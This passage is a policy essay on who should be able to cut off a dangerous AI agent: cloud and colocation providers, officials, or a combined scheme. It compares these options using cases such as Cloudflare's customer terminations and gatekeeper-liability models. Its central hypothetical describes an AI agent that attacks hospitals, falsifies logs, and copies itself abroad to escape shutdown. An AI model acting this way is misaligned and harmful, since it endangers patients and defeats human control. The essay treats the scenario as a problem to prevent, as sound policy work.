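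Prince told his staff he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to kick the site off the internet, according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*. "No one should have that power," he added.

In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince said the tipping point was a claim by the people behind the site that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. Cloudflare's terms let it drop customers at its sole discretion, so he did not need to show that they had broken any rule. He still called the decision dangerous. The first requests to drop the site had come from hackers who wanted to attack it, and the few companies with networks large enough to protect a site against such attacks could largely decide what stayed online. Prince thought that people should be able to know the rules a system will apply to them, and that police, legislators and courts had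 the "political legitimacy" to restrict content, while companies did not. He also expected it to be harder to refuse the next government that wanted a site removed.

EFF also warned that the Daily Stormer takedown set a dangerous precedent (Morris, 2017, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is ‘Dangerous’ for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*). Cloudflare later said that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and, in 2019, the forum 8chan, authoritarian governments asked it to stop protecting human rights groups.

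In 2022 campaigners asked Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed transgender people and others. Prince refused at first. He compared Cloudflare to a telephone company, which does not cut people off for saying awful things, and said that dropping sites in the past "doesn't mean we were right when we did", according to Shacknews' *Cloudflare affirms that it is unlikely to end service*. Cloudflare also compared itself to a fire department that protects every house regardless of the owner's character, and noted that more than 20% of the web used its security services.

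Days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms because it feared an immediate threat to human life, Fortune (2022) reported, and it again called its own decision dangerous. *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, had criticised the initial refusal. It argued that police and lawmakers ought to deal with such harassment but in practice did not, which made Cloudflare a "legitimate pressure point".

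Cutting off an AI agent that is breaking into hospitals is easier to defend than dropping the Daily Stormer, because the provider is objecting to an attack rather than an opinion. Kiwi Farms is a closer parallel, because Cloudflare blocked it in an emergency, on its own view of the danger, just after explaining why it should not make such decisions. Prince had asked in 2017 for a framework to govern these choices, but five years later he was still making them without one.

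### Costs to people who never agreed

The premise that the people affected did not consent is true of broad shutdowns but much less true of narrow ones. If a provider revokes one agent's credentials, the loss may fall only on the firm that runs the agent, which accepted the provider's terms. But hundreds of clinics may lose their records if the provider closes a software company's whole account, and neither the clinics nor their patients agreed to those terms. A firm should therefore be held more accountable for broader shutdowns.

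Leaving the agent running also harms people who never agreed to it. The patients of a hospital under attack did not choose the attacker's cloud provider, so a defender of private shutdowns can cite their lack of consent as an argument against inaction. This is a good reply to anyone who wants firms never to act, but it does not help a clinic that loses its records in a mistaken shutdown.

The earlier calculation of when a suspension is worthwhile has a similar gap, because it adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. A shutdown can prevent $50 million of harm to hospitals and still impose a loss on a small clinic that never chose to take that risk for their sake. Compensation would address much of the clinic's complaint, but it cannot undo an injury to a patient.

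### Which powers should answer to the public

As stated, the second premise covers too much. A bakery that closes can disappoint a whole village, but few people think the villagers should have a vote on it. K. Sabeel Rahman, a legal scholar, has proposed a way to identify the private services that do need public control. In a 2017 article reviewed in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, he defines infrastructure as goods and services that meet three conditions:

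- large providers have an advantage, so a few firms tend to dominate;
- access makes many other economic and social activities possible; and
- users become vulnerable to exploitation or subordination if they lose access.

The big cloud providers meet all three. Building data centres around the world costs many billions of dollars, hospitals and banks depend on them, and a customer that loses its servers may have to stop work. Electric utilities fit even better, which is why the law already gives them a duty to serve. A small colocation operator is a less clear case. It has many competitors, but its tenants cannot move racks of machines overnight, so they are just as vulnerable during the emergency.

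*Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (Anderson 2015) argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when those in charge treat their decisions as none of the subjects' business. Anderson was writing about employers, who can dismiss American workers for almost any reason, and her definition fits cloud providers only in part. AWS can punish a customer for breaking its rules, but it does not direct the customer's working day, and if the customer is a clinic, its patients take no orders from AWS.

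Philip Pettit's idea of domination fits the patients better, because it does not depend on anyone giving orders. He defines people as free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone, but who is still unfree because the master could change his mind. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider with a perfect record could still dominate its customers if only its goodwill stopped it from cutting them off.

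A critic might reply that almost anyone could then count as dominating somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". However, the law around a power matters as much as the power itself. A data centre technician, for instance, could disconnect a clinic at any moment, but he would lose his job and might go to prison, so the clinic can reasonably ignore the possibility. It has more reason to worry about the provider, whose contract permits many suspensions and excludes most damages.

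Pettit's followers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some hold the procedural view that power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules and procedures known to everyone concerned. Others hold the democratic view that the people affected must control it themselves, at least indirectly. Prince's 2017 decision fails both tests, because Cloudflare had published no rule that it would drop customers for claiming its support. The AWS contract does somewhat better on the procedural test, because it requires a reasonable judgment, but outsiders cannot enforce it.

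In an emergency, the procedural test is more practical, because a provider can follow rules it published in advance but cannot stop to consult a clinic's patients. The democratic test is better applied to the people who write those rules. Rahman (2018), in *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities*, similarly wants regulators' oversight of infrastructure to be more democratically accountable.

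### Whom infrastructure firms answer to

Infrastructure firms answer to shareholders, to courts and, within the limits of their contracts, to customers. Customers can also leave, which some republican thinkers count as a check on power. A shopkeeper who can choose among ten wholesalers, for example, has little to fear from any one of them. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) notes that Pettit cites with approval Adam Smith's belief that markets could reduce dependence and domination.

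Cloud customers have fewer choices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google take more than 60% of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure, and moving a large system from one to another can take months. Parler needed about five weeks to return with a new host. The risk of losing customers may restrain a provider that regularly suspends them carelessly, but it does not help a customer whose servers are already off. A patient has even less influence, because she did not choose the cloud company her clinic's software supplier uses.

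Outsiders also find it hard to learn what providers do. The Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation*, a paper about cloud services, notes that providers often don't have to disclose how they moderate customers' content or respond to removal requests. The objection is therefore overstated for customers, but close to true for everyone who depends on them.

### Investors, suppliers and competitors

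Infrastructure firms also have interests that could distort their judgment. The three largest cloud providers each own part of a leading AI developer, rent computers to it, and sell models that compete with it.

| Provider | Investments in developers | Rents computing to | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024; up to $50 billion in OpenAI, mostly conditional, announced in February 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Nova |
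| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion in Anthropic, announced in November 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | MAI |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gemini |

New funding rounds change these stakes, so the figures are accurate only for the dates shown. Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies, has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

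A provider can be tempted at once to spare a developer it partly owns and to hurt one that competes with it. Suppose Google received similar complaints in the same week about an agent built on Anthropic's model and one built by a small company that no cloud provider has invested in. Google's security staff might in good faith ask for more evidence in the first case, because a mistake there would cost more and the customer would have better lawyers. Nobody outside Google would see that it had required more evidence for one complaint than for the other.

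Rahman's toolkit includes what he calls firewalls, which keep a necessary service apart from business practices that might corrupt it. The strongest version would bar cloud providers from owning AI developers or building their own models. That would break up much of the present industry, which is a drastic way to improve a few emergency decisions. A lighter version would let a security team decide on suspensions without consulting the managers who handle investments and models, and require it to apply the same standard of evidence to every customer.

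An independent reviewer should also look at refusals to act. The model safe harbor has a reviewer check suspensions of direct competitors, but a provider could also protect its own investment by not suspending a developer it partly owns. If two or more victims complain about such a developer, the safe harbor could require the provider to send the reviewer the complaints and its reasons for inaction within a day.

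### When the state holds the switch

The main reply to the objection is that a government might use the power worse. A cloud provider can suspend only its own customers, who may find another host, whereas a government can order every provider to act at once and sometimes wants to silence the people it cuts off.

#### The "internet kill switch" bill

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the President declare a cyber emergency, during which officials could order the owners of critical networks to take protective measures for renewable 30-day periods. Defending the bill on television, Lieberman said that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch.

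The following January, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of its country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. The senators' next version expressly denied the President any authority to shut down the internet, but Congress did not pass it. According to Reason, people feared the original plan would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

#### BART's mobile-phone shutoff

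In August 2011, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a public agency that runs trains around San Francisco, switched off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours. Protesters were planning a demonstration over the death of Charles Hill, whom a BART police officer had shot in July, and BART expected them to coordinate by mobile phone. The shutdown also prevented other passengers from making calls, including calls to the emergency services.

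Voters elect BART's board, so the agency answered to the public in a way that Cloudflare does not. The elections did not prevent the shutoff, but public control led to rules for later ones. In December 2011 the board published a policy limiting future shutoffs to extraordinary circumstances. Two years later California passed a law that generally requires government agencies to get a court order before they interrupt communications. In an extreme emergency an agency can act first, but it must then apply to a judge within hours. Nobody could make Cloudflare adopt comparable rules after 2017.

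#### The federal wireless protocol

The federal government has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks, called Standard Operating Procedure 303. Officials adopted it in 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities had cut off mobile service in New York's road tunnels because they worried that terrorists might use phones to set off bombs. Under the procedure, state or federal security officials send a request to a coordination centre. Its staff ask a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then notify the mobile companies.

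Elected officials oversee the Department of Homeland Security, but the people whose phones it might cut off cannot read the questions it would use to decide. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for the document containing them in 2012 and sued the department the following year. A federal judge ruled for the group, but in 2015 an appeals court held that the department could withhold information if releasing it might endanger lives. It told the judge to consider whether some parts could be released safely. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

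The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 drew a similar complaint about missing standards. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with guardrails against arbitrary use.

#### People without a vote

An elected government answers only to its own voters, but American cloud companies serve customers all over the world. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the press reported that he had since lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court itself. Khan, who is British, could not vote against the officials who imposed the sanctions. Microsoft's customers in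 Europe began to ask what other services they might lose under an American order.

These cases weaken the assumption that public power is accountable to the people it affects, but they don't show that private power is better. BART's critics could go to their elected board and their state legislature, and they won changes from both. The better comparison is between a government and a firm with similar published rules and similarly accessible courts. In an emergency, the firm will usually be faster, but the government will usually have the stronger claim to decide for everyone.

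### Government pressure on private firms

A government can also use a provider's shutdown power without taking responsibility for it, by informally asking the provider to suspend a customer. The First Amendment limits this.

Soon after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, met executives of the Lloyd's insurance market. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she offered to go easy on unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA could pursue its claim, because officials may not coerce private firms into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

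Officials may still try to persuade firms. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the firm, whether the firm perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA won on that point, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from its damages claim because earlier decisions had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

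The ruling would help a developer if an official threatened its cloud account because its chatbot criticised the President. It would help much less if the official made the threat because the developer's agent was breaking into hospital computers, which is not protected speech. The case is harder when an official dislikes a developer's politics and also has some evidence of a security risk, because a judge would have to decide which of the two explained the threat.

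The customer would first have to find out about the call. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their request for an order against the officials, largely because they had not linked specific removals to specific officials or shown that the same thing was likely to happen again. A suspended cloud customer would have similar trouble linking the suspension to an official. The model clause would help by requiring a firm that wants immunity to tell the customer about any official request. A legislature might allow a short delay if disclosure would endanger an investigation.

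### Giving public power to private bodies

Congress might instead give private firms official authority over AI systems, for example by letting an industry board order every cloud provider to stop serving a dangerous developer. The Constitution also limits this kind of delegation, although the exact limits are unsettled.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In 2022 it began a fast-track case to expel the broker Alpine Securities. Expulsion would have taken effect at once and put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that expulsion before SEC review was unconstitutional, because a private body may help a government agency but must remain under its control.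 The court allowed FINRA to continue its hearing but not to expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Later that month it upheld a federal telephone subsidy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helps calculate the charges that pay for the subsidy, but the Court found that the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decision. The Court then told lower courts to reconsider several disputes about a private authority that regulates horse racing.

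None of this stops AWS from suspending a customer under its own contract, because AWS is using its rights as a business rather than power that Congress gave it. A safe harbor probably raises no problem, since it only changes who can sue. An emergency order is easy to defend if an official makes the decision and the data centre carries it out. The hypothetical industry board would be hard to defend if it could permanently exclude a developer before any agency reviewed the case. A cut-off lasting a few hours, with prompt agency review, would be easier to defend.

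The board's membership would also matter. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, partly because their interests might conflict with those of the firms they would control. Cloud providers that sell their own models would similarly have power over independent developers they compete with.

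### How discretion, immunity and duties change the objection

Letting firms suspend AI systems at their own discretion does not answer the objection that they are unelected. Customers can rely on their contracts, but everyone else depends mostly on the firms' goodwill.

A simple safe harbor makes infrastructure firms less accountable, because lawsuits are one of the few ways to hold them responsible for a bad suspension. The conditions in the model clause add accountability, because a firm that wants immunity must check its evidence, notify an agency and disclose official requests. AWS's contract requires none of these steps today.

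But AWS could ignore the safe harbor, keep its suspensions private and rely on its contract. The conditions would then bind mainly the smaller firms, which have less power over the public. Congress could prevent this by turning the most important conditions into duties. Any large provider that suspended an AI system in an emergency would have to report and explain the suspension, whether or not it wanted immunity.

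An emergency order moves the decision to an official who answers, at least indirectly, to voters. The firm still chooses how to carry out the order, and that choice can matter more than the order itself. If an operator says that its only switch controls a whole row of cabinets, the official has no easy way to check this during an emergency. Standing duties help because an inspector can find out beforehand what each switch controls.

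Some safeguards work whoever makes the decision:

| Safeguard | Which part of the objection it answers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow steps and compensation | People bear costs that they never agreed to | Money cannot repair a death or serious injury |
| Published criteria | The firm or official can act arbitrarily | Somebody still has to judge the evidence |
| Outside review | The firm judges its own case, often with a financial interest | The review usually comes after the shutdown |
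| Reports to the legislature | Those affected have no say in the rules | Foreign users have no representatives there |
| Appeal | A mistaken shutdown continues | It is slow, and may be open only to the firm's customer |

A provider can avoid most of the risk that published criteria will help attackers by publishing its standard but not its detection methods. The government cited that risk as its reason for keeping its wireless protocol secret. A provider could say, for example, that it will block an account's outgoing traffic if two victims' logs match its own records, without revealing which traffic patterns set off an alarm.

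Reports to a legislature work best if they include false alarms and refusals to act. Legislators would learn little from a list of successful shutdowns about whether providers are lenient with companies they have invested in. The reports could name the provider but not the customer, so that an innocent company does not lose business from being named.

Others besides the company that lost its account need to be able to appeal. A clinic that depends on that account should be able to ask for its own records back, even if the provider was right to suspend everything else. The clinic would only have to show that the provider can restore the records without letting the agent out again, and would not have to argue about whether the agent was dangerous.

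Rahman's last remedy is a public option, a basic service that the state provides so that people do not depend entirely on private firms. A publicly owned cloud could keep spare copies of hospital records and put them online when a private provider fails or cuts off a supplier. Its managers would answer to elected officials. But those officials would then have the power to cut off service themselves, so hospitals would need the same published rules and right of appeal against them.

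## The three options compared on one emergency

The law already penalises some people for failing to stop other people's wrongs. Banks must turn away criminals' money, and auditors must not approve accounts they know to be false. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when such penalties make sense. He used the term gatekeeper liability for penalties on private parties who can "disrupt misconduct" by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An infrastructure firm fits that description because an AI agent needs machines, electricity and a network to attack anybody.

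Kraakman thought the approach was likely to work under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries to go elsewhere.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

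The colocation operator in the Brown case meets the first two conditions. No fine can deter the agent, and the firm running it believes that nothing is wrong. The operator earns rent from that firm and nothing from the hospitals under attack. The third condition holds only while the agent runs nowhere else. A company that loses its auditor must persuade another to sign its accounts, but an agent that has copied itself to a foreign data centre can keep running without the operator.

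The fourth condition is the weakest, because the operator cannot inspect its tenant's machines. But it can easily compare a victim's logs with its own traffic records. Kraakman's theory therefore supports a duty to respond to complaints more strongly than a duty to search for rogue agents.

### How certain a firm has to be

A simple model shows how the law changes the amount of evidence a self-interested firm would want before cutting off a customer. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

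Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would do, and *e* the chance that a suspension would avert that harm. *C* is the cost of the suspension to society as a whole. On average, society gains from suspending if

*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Unlike the earlier calculation, which included the harm from a suspension only when the alarm was false, this one includes it every time, because customers lose service whether or not the alarm is real. It also accounts for the possibility that a suspension fails.

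The firm considers only its own gains and losses. *R* is the business it would lose by suspending, and *L* is now the liability it expects. *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the firm itself, for example through its reputation, and *F* is the penalty for doing nothing in a real emergency. The firm suspends if

*p* > (*R* + *L*) / (*esH* + *F*).

Suppose an agent could do $10 billion of harm, and suspending it would cost society $50 million and have an even chance of averting the harm. Society gains from the suspension if the harm is more than 1% likely. Suppose also that suspending the agent would cost the firm $20 million in lost business and an expected $20 million in liability, and that the firm would bear 5% of the harm.

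| Legal position | Expected liability (*L*) | Penalty for inaction (*F*) | The firm suspends if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | $20 million | None | 16% |
| Safe harbor | None | None | 8% |
| Safe harbor and moderate penalty | None | $1 billion | 1.6% |
| Safe harbor and heavy penalty | None | $4 billion | About 0.5% |

The safe harbor halves the firm's threshold for suspending a customer, but leaves it at eight times society's because the firm still loses business and still ignores 95% of the harm. A penalty of $1.75 billion with the safe harbor, or $3.75 billion without it, would bring the firm's threshold down to society's. With the safe harbor and a $4 billion penalty, the firm would suspend a customer even when the danger was only 0.5% likely, costing society $50 million to avert an average of $25 million of harm.

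Even the right threshold can produce many false alarms. If a firm carried out 100 suspensions that each had a 1% chance of being justified, about 99 of them would hit innocent customers. The suspensions would still break even, costing $5 billion in total and averting $5 billion of harm on average. But few legislatures would tolerate that for long if those customers had to bear their own losses.

The result depends heavily on the firm's share of the harm. Five per cent of $10 billion is $500 million, which is a lot for a colocation operator to expect to lose because of one tenant. If the operator's share were 0.5%, its threshold under discretion would be 160%, so it would not act even if it were certain of the danger. A safe harbor would lower the threshold only to 80%.

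Firms could lose less business than they fear. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argued in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents will win customers their competitors cannot. There is no evidence yet that hospitals and banks choose data centres for the same reason, but if they came to do so, a reputation for acting quickly would lower *R*.

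Society's threshold also depends on *e*, the chance that a suspension works. For the incidents in which Gruetzemacher considers regaining control impossible, *e* is zero and no suspension is worth its cost. If *e* is 5%, society's threshold rises to 10%. A firm with a safe harbor that faces a $1 billion penalty would still suspend at about 2%, because the penalty applies whether or not a suspension would have worked. A statute should therefore penalise inaction only where acting would probably have helped.

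A penalty of $1.75 billion is also more than many colocation operators are worth, so they could not pay it in full. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US House of Representatives, sets a maximum penalty of $20 million a day, which would take 88 days to reach that sum. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts when setting the amount. The bill penalises companies for disobeying an order or neglecting their preparations, so it gives them no direct reason to stop an attack before an order arrives.

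### Forgery, malice and waiting for somebody else

The model treats *p* as an honest estimate, but forged evidence can raise it. Under discretion, a forger has to convince the firm that the chance of a real emergency is about one in six, while with the $1 billion penalty, one in sixty is enough. A heavy penalty therefore makes the forger's task easier, unless the law excuses a firm that checks the evidence and finds nothing to corroborate it.

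A firm may also want to suspend a customer for commercial gain. A cloud provider could gain business by shutting down a rival's model, which would make *R* negative. If it stood to gain $10 million and expected $20 million in liability, it would suspend at a 4% chance of danger. With an unconditional safe harbor, it would suspend even if it knew there was no danger. The model clause's evidence checks and its exception for competition claims are meant to prevent this.

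The model also includes only one firm. Andrew Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article about securities fraud, criticises earlier scholars for making the same assumption. Lawyers, bankers and accountants often work on one transaction, and each one's failure can depend on what the others do. An AI agent in leased cabinets similarly depends on a colocation operator, several transit providers and a utility. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody else will stop the agent, its expected benefit from acting halves, and its threshold doubles to 32% under discretion and 16% with a safe harbor.

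The other firms can reason the same way, and the agent keeps running while they all wait. A legislature can reduce this problem by making one firm responsible for responding first. In the Brown case, that firm should be the colocation operator, because it controls the building and can reach every cable that leaves the tenant's cabinets.

### The call at two in the morning

To compare the three options, suppose that a hospital calls the colocation operator one night to report an attack, and that the attack is real. The times and probabilities, like the dollar figures, are invented.

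- *02:00.* The hospital sends logs that trace the intrusion to the tenant's cabinets. The operator thinks there is a 5% chance of a real emergency, because callers often make mistakes.
- *03:00.* The operator's traffic records match the logs, and its estimate rises to 12%. The tenant answers the phone, checks its falsified logs and says that everything is normal.
- *05:30.* An electric utility reports an intrusion from the same cabinets. The estimate rises to 40%.
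- *08:00.* The agent finishes copying itself to machines abroad, after which disconnecting the cabinets achieves little.

An operator needs three hours to find and unplug all of the tenant's cables if it has never rehearsed, and 30 minutes if it has.

Under discretion, the operator in the model waits until its estimate passes 16%, when the utility calls at 05:30. Without a rehearsal, it finishes the shutdown at 08:30, half an hour too late. With a safe harbor, its threshold is 8%, so it decides at 03:00. By then it has the second source of evidence that the model clause requires and has tried to reach the tenant. It finishes at 06:00, two hours before the agent can escape.

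The timing of an emergency order depends on how quickly an official hears about the attack. If the hospital reaches the right agency at 02:30 and officials need four hours to check the evidence and make the required findings, the order arrives at 06:30. A rehearsed operator then finishes at 07:00, and an unrehearsed one at 09:30. Four hours may be optimistic, because the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. This requirement strengthens the doubts about speed that Adam Thierer expressed to Reason.

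Orders can also slow the operator down. If it gets immunity for obeying an order but none for acting alone, its lawyers will tell it to wait for an order, even after the second victim calls.

| | Discretion | Safe harbor | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The victims | The victims | The victims, who must also alert an official |
| Who may act | The operator, within its contract | The operator, with immunity if it meets the conditions | The official; the operator too, at its own risk |
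| Who must act | Nobody | Nobody | The operator, once the order arrives |
| Who pays for the suspension | The tenant, or the operator if it breached the contract | The tenant | The tenant, unless the law provides compensation |
| Where it stalls | The operator wants stronger evidence | The operator may have little to gain by acting | Officials hear late or take too long |
| Cut off without a rehearsal | 08:30 | 06:00 | 09:30 |
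| Cut off after a rehearsal | 06:00 | 03:30 | 07:00 |

In this example, a rehearsal saves as much time as the safe harbor. An operator that had practised would finish by 06:00 under plain discretion. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. They also warn that an agent might break into the computer systems that officials and firms need for a shutdown, which is another reason to rehearse unplugging cables by hand.

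Earlier warning could save far more time. The agent has been attacking organisations for weeks by the time the hospital calls. If the operator had a standing duty to log complaints, the hospital's call might be the fifth about the same cabinets, and the operator might then be justified in acting within minutes.

Developers hope to avoid the phone calls. Axios reported that OpenAI's aim after the Hugging Face attack is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A colocation operator could not copy OpenAI's method because it cannot see the agents' written reasoning.

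### The same call as a false alarm

Now suppose the traffic comes from an authorised security test. The operator's estimate still rises to 12% at 03:00, because its records still match the hospital's logs. At 05:00 the manager of the test wakes up, sees the messages and explains the traffic.

If the tenant is innocent, it would lose nothing under discretion, because the operator would still be waiting for better evidence. It would also lose nothing if only the government could act, because officials would still be checking the facts. With a safe harbor, a rehearsed operator would have cut the cabinets off at 03:30 and would restore them soon after 05:00. The tenant would lose about an hour and a half of service, and the compensation fund would cover part of its loss. If there were a real agent, however, the delay under the first two options would let it escape.

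If the manager sleeps until noon, the emergency order causes the most trouble. A second hospital in the test complains at 05:30, and the order arrives an hour later. Once the manager explains the situation, an operator that acted on its own can reconnect the tenant immediately, but an operator under an order has to wait for an official to lift it. Under a procedure like the AI Kill Switch Act's, that could take five days or more.

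Mistakes also cost more when the government shuts down a widely used model instead of one tenant's cabinets. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the June order against Anthropic cut off British users without warning. If a shutdown cost society $1 billion instead of $50 million and the other figures stayed the same, the danger would have to be more than 20% likely to justify it.

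Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that officials could do economic harm by using such a power "too aggressively or without clear standards". According to the article, smaller companies would suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single frontier model. An order against a popular model should therefore require much stronger evidence than an order to disconnect one tenant.

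### Combining the options

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A single answer need not cover the whole emergency. A statute could let the firm decide at first and the government afterwards:

1. *Beforehand.* Standing duties require the operator to collect complaints, report credible ones to an agency and rehearse isolating a tenant.
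2. *The first 72 hours.* A safe harbor protects the operator if it takes a narrow step on checked evidence and tells the agency.
3. *Confirmation.* Within those 72 hours, an official reviews the suspension. If the official confirms it in writing, it becomes an emergency order with a fixed end date, compliance immunity for the operator and public compensation if the alarm turns out to be false.
4. *Refusal or silence.* If the official rejects the suspension, the operator has to restore service. If the official does not answer, the immunity ends, and the operator can restore service, go to a judge, or continue at its own legal risk.

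If silence extended the suspension, an official could keep an innocent company offline by ignoring its file. Ending the immunity when the official doesn't respond forces the official to take responsibility for any longer shutdown. An overworked agency could still miss the deadline in a genuine emergency, so the operator needs the option of going to a judge.

#### British banks and suspicious payments

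British banks already follow a sequence much like this one. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can report it to the National Crime Agency and hold the payment while it waits for consent. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the bank must normally hold the payment for up to 31 more days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order. A judge can extend that period.

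Under the scheme, such a sequence can cost the customer money. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC after it delayed several of his transfers in 2006 and 2007, and claimed the delays had lost him more than $300 million. After years of litigation over what the bank's staff had been thinking, the High Court rejected his claim in 2012 because it accepted that they had genuinely suspected money laundering. Parliament added express protection for good-faith reports in 2015.

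It also shows that firms may act too readily when they fear inaction more than error. Bank staff can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion, and they face much less risk from reporting too often. In 2019 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, found that banks and other businesses were sending many reports of little use. A firm facing the $4 billion penalty in the model would have the same incentive to act too readily.

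#### A duty to report

The penalty for not reporting an emergency could be much smaller than the penalty for not stopping one. If a report costs an operator $10,000 in staff time, a $1 million penalty is enough to make it report any danger more than 1% likely. An operator can afford $1 million, and a mistaken report does far less damage than a mistaken suspension.

Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed a duty of this kind for lawyers, accountants and other gatekeepers in finance. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), gatekeepers would have to report clients they suspected of wrongdoing but would not have to do anything else to stop them. The duty would supplement existing liability rules.

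In the combined scheme, the operator's report would alert the government even when the operator was unwilling to act. Suppose the operator in the real emergency reported the matching logs at 03:00 but refused to disconnect a good customer. If the officials had not heard from the hospital and again needed four hours, their order would arrive at 07:00. An operator that had rehearsed the shutdown would finish it by 07:30, half an hour before the agent finished copying itself. The order could also name several transit providers at once, so none would wait for the others.

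#### Who has proposed the parts

Most of the parts already appear in separate proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act combines standing duties, emergency orders and government audits of compliance, but it lacks a safe harbor, compliance immunity and compensation. Australia's infrastructure law gives immunity to firms that follow a government direction, but no similar protection to firms that act before one.

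Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers enforcement tasks that include disabling uncontrollable systems, such as an AI that spreads like a computer worm. That example is close to the Brown case, but their summary of the providers' roles sets no fixed period for providers to act before an official takes over.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer announced in September 2026, could improve preparations for such an emergency. According to ITPro, it would have a federal standards institute develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. Gottheimer complained that nobody can see the agents running in American networks or verify who built them. If the guidelines made agents easier to identify, the operator in the example could spend less than an hour matching logs.

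#### How the sequence could go wrong

A provider could misuse the first 72 hours by suspending a rival, restoring it just before the deadline and suspending it again. The law should therefore protect only one suspension for each set of evidence. The rival could still lose three days of business, so the law would also have to keep the exception for competition claims.

Officials could also confirm suspensions too readily. An official who releases a real agent may have to answer to Congress for the next attack, while keeping an innocent tenant offline may bring complaints only from the tenant's lawyers. Public compensation would partly correct this if the agency had to pay, from its own budget, for wrongful shutdowns from the moment it confirmed them. The payments should be large enough for the agency's managers to notice, but not so large that they hesitate to keep an agent away from a hospital.
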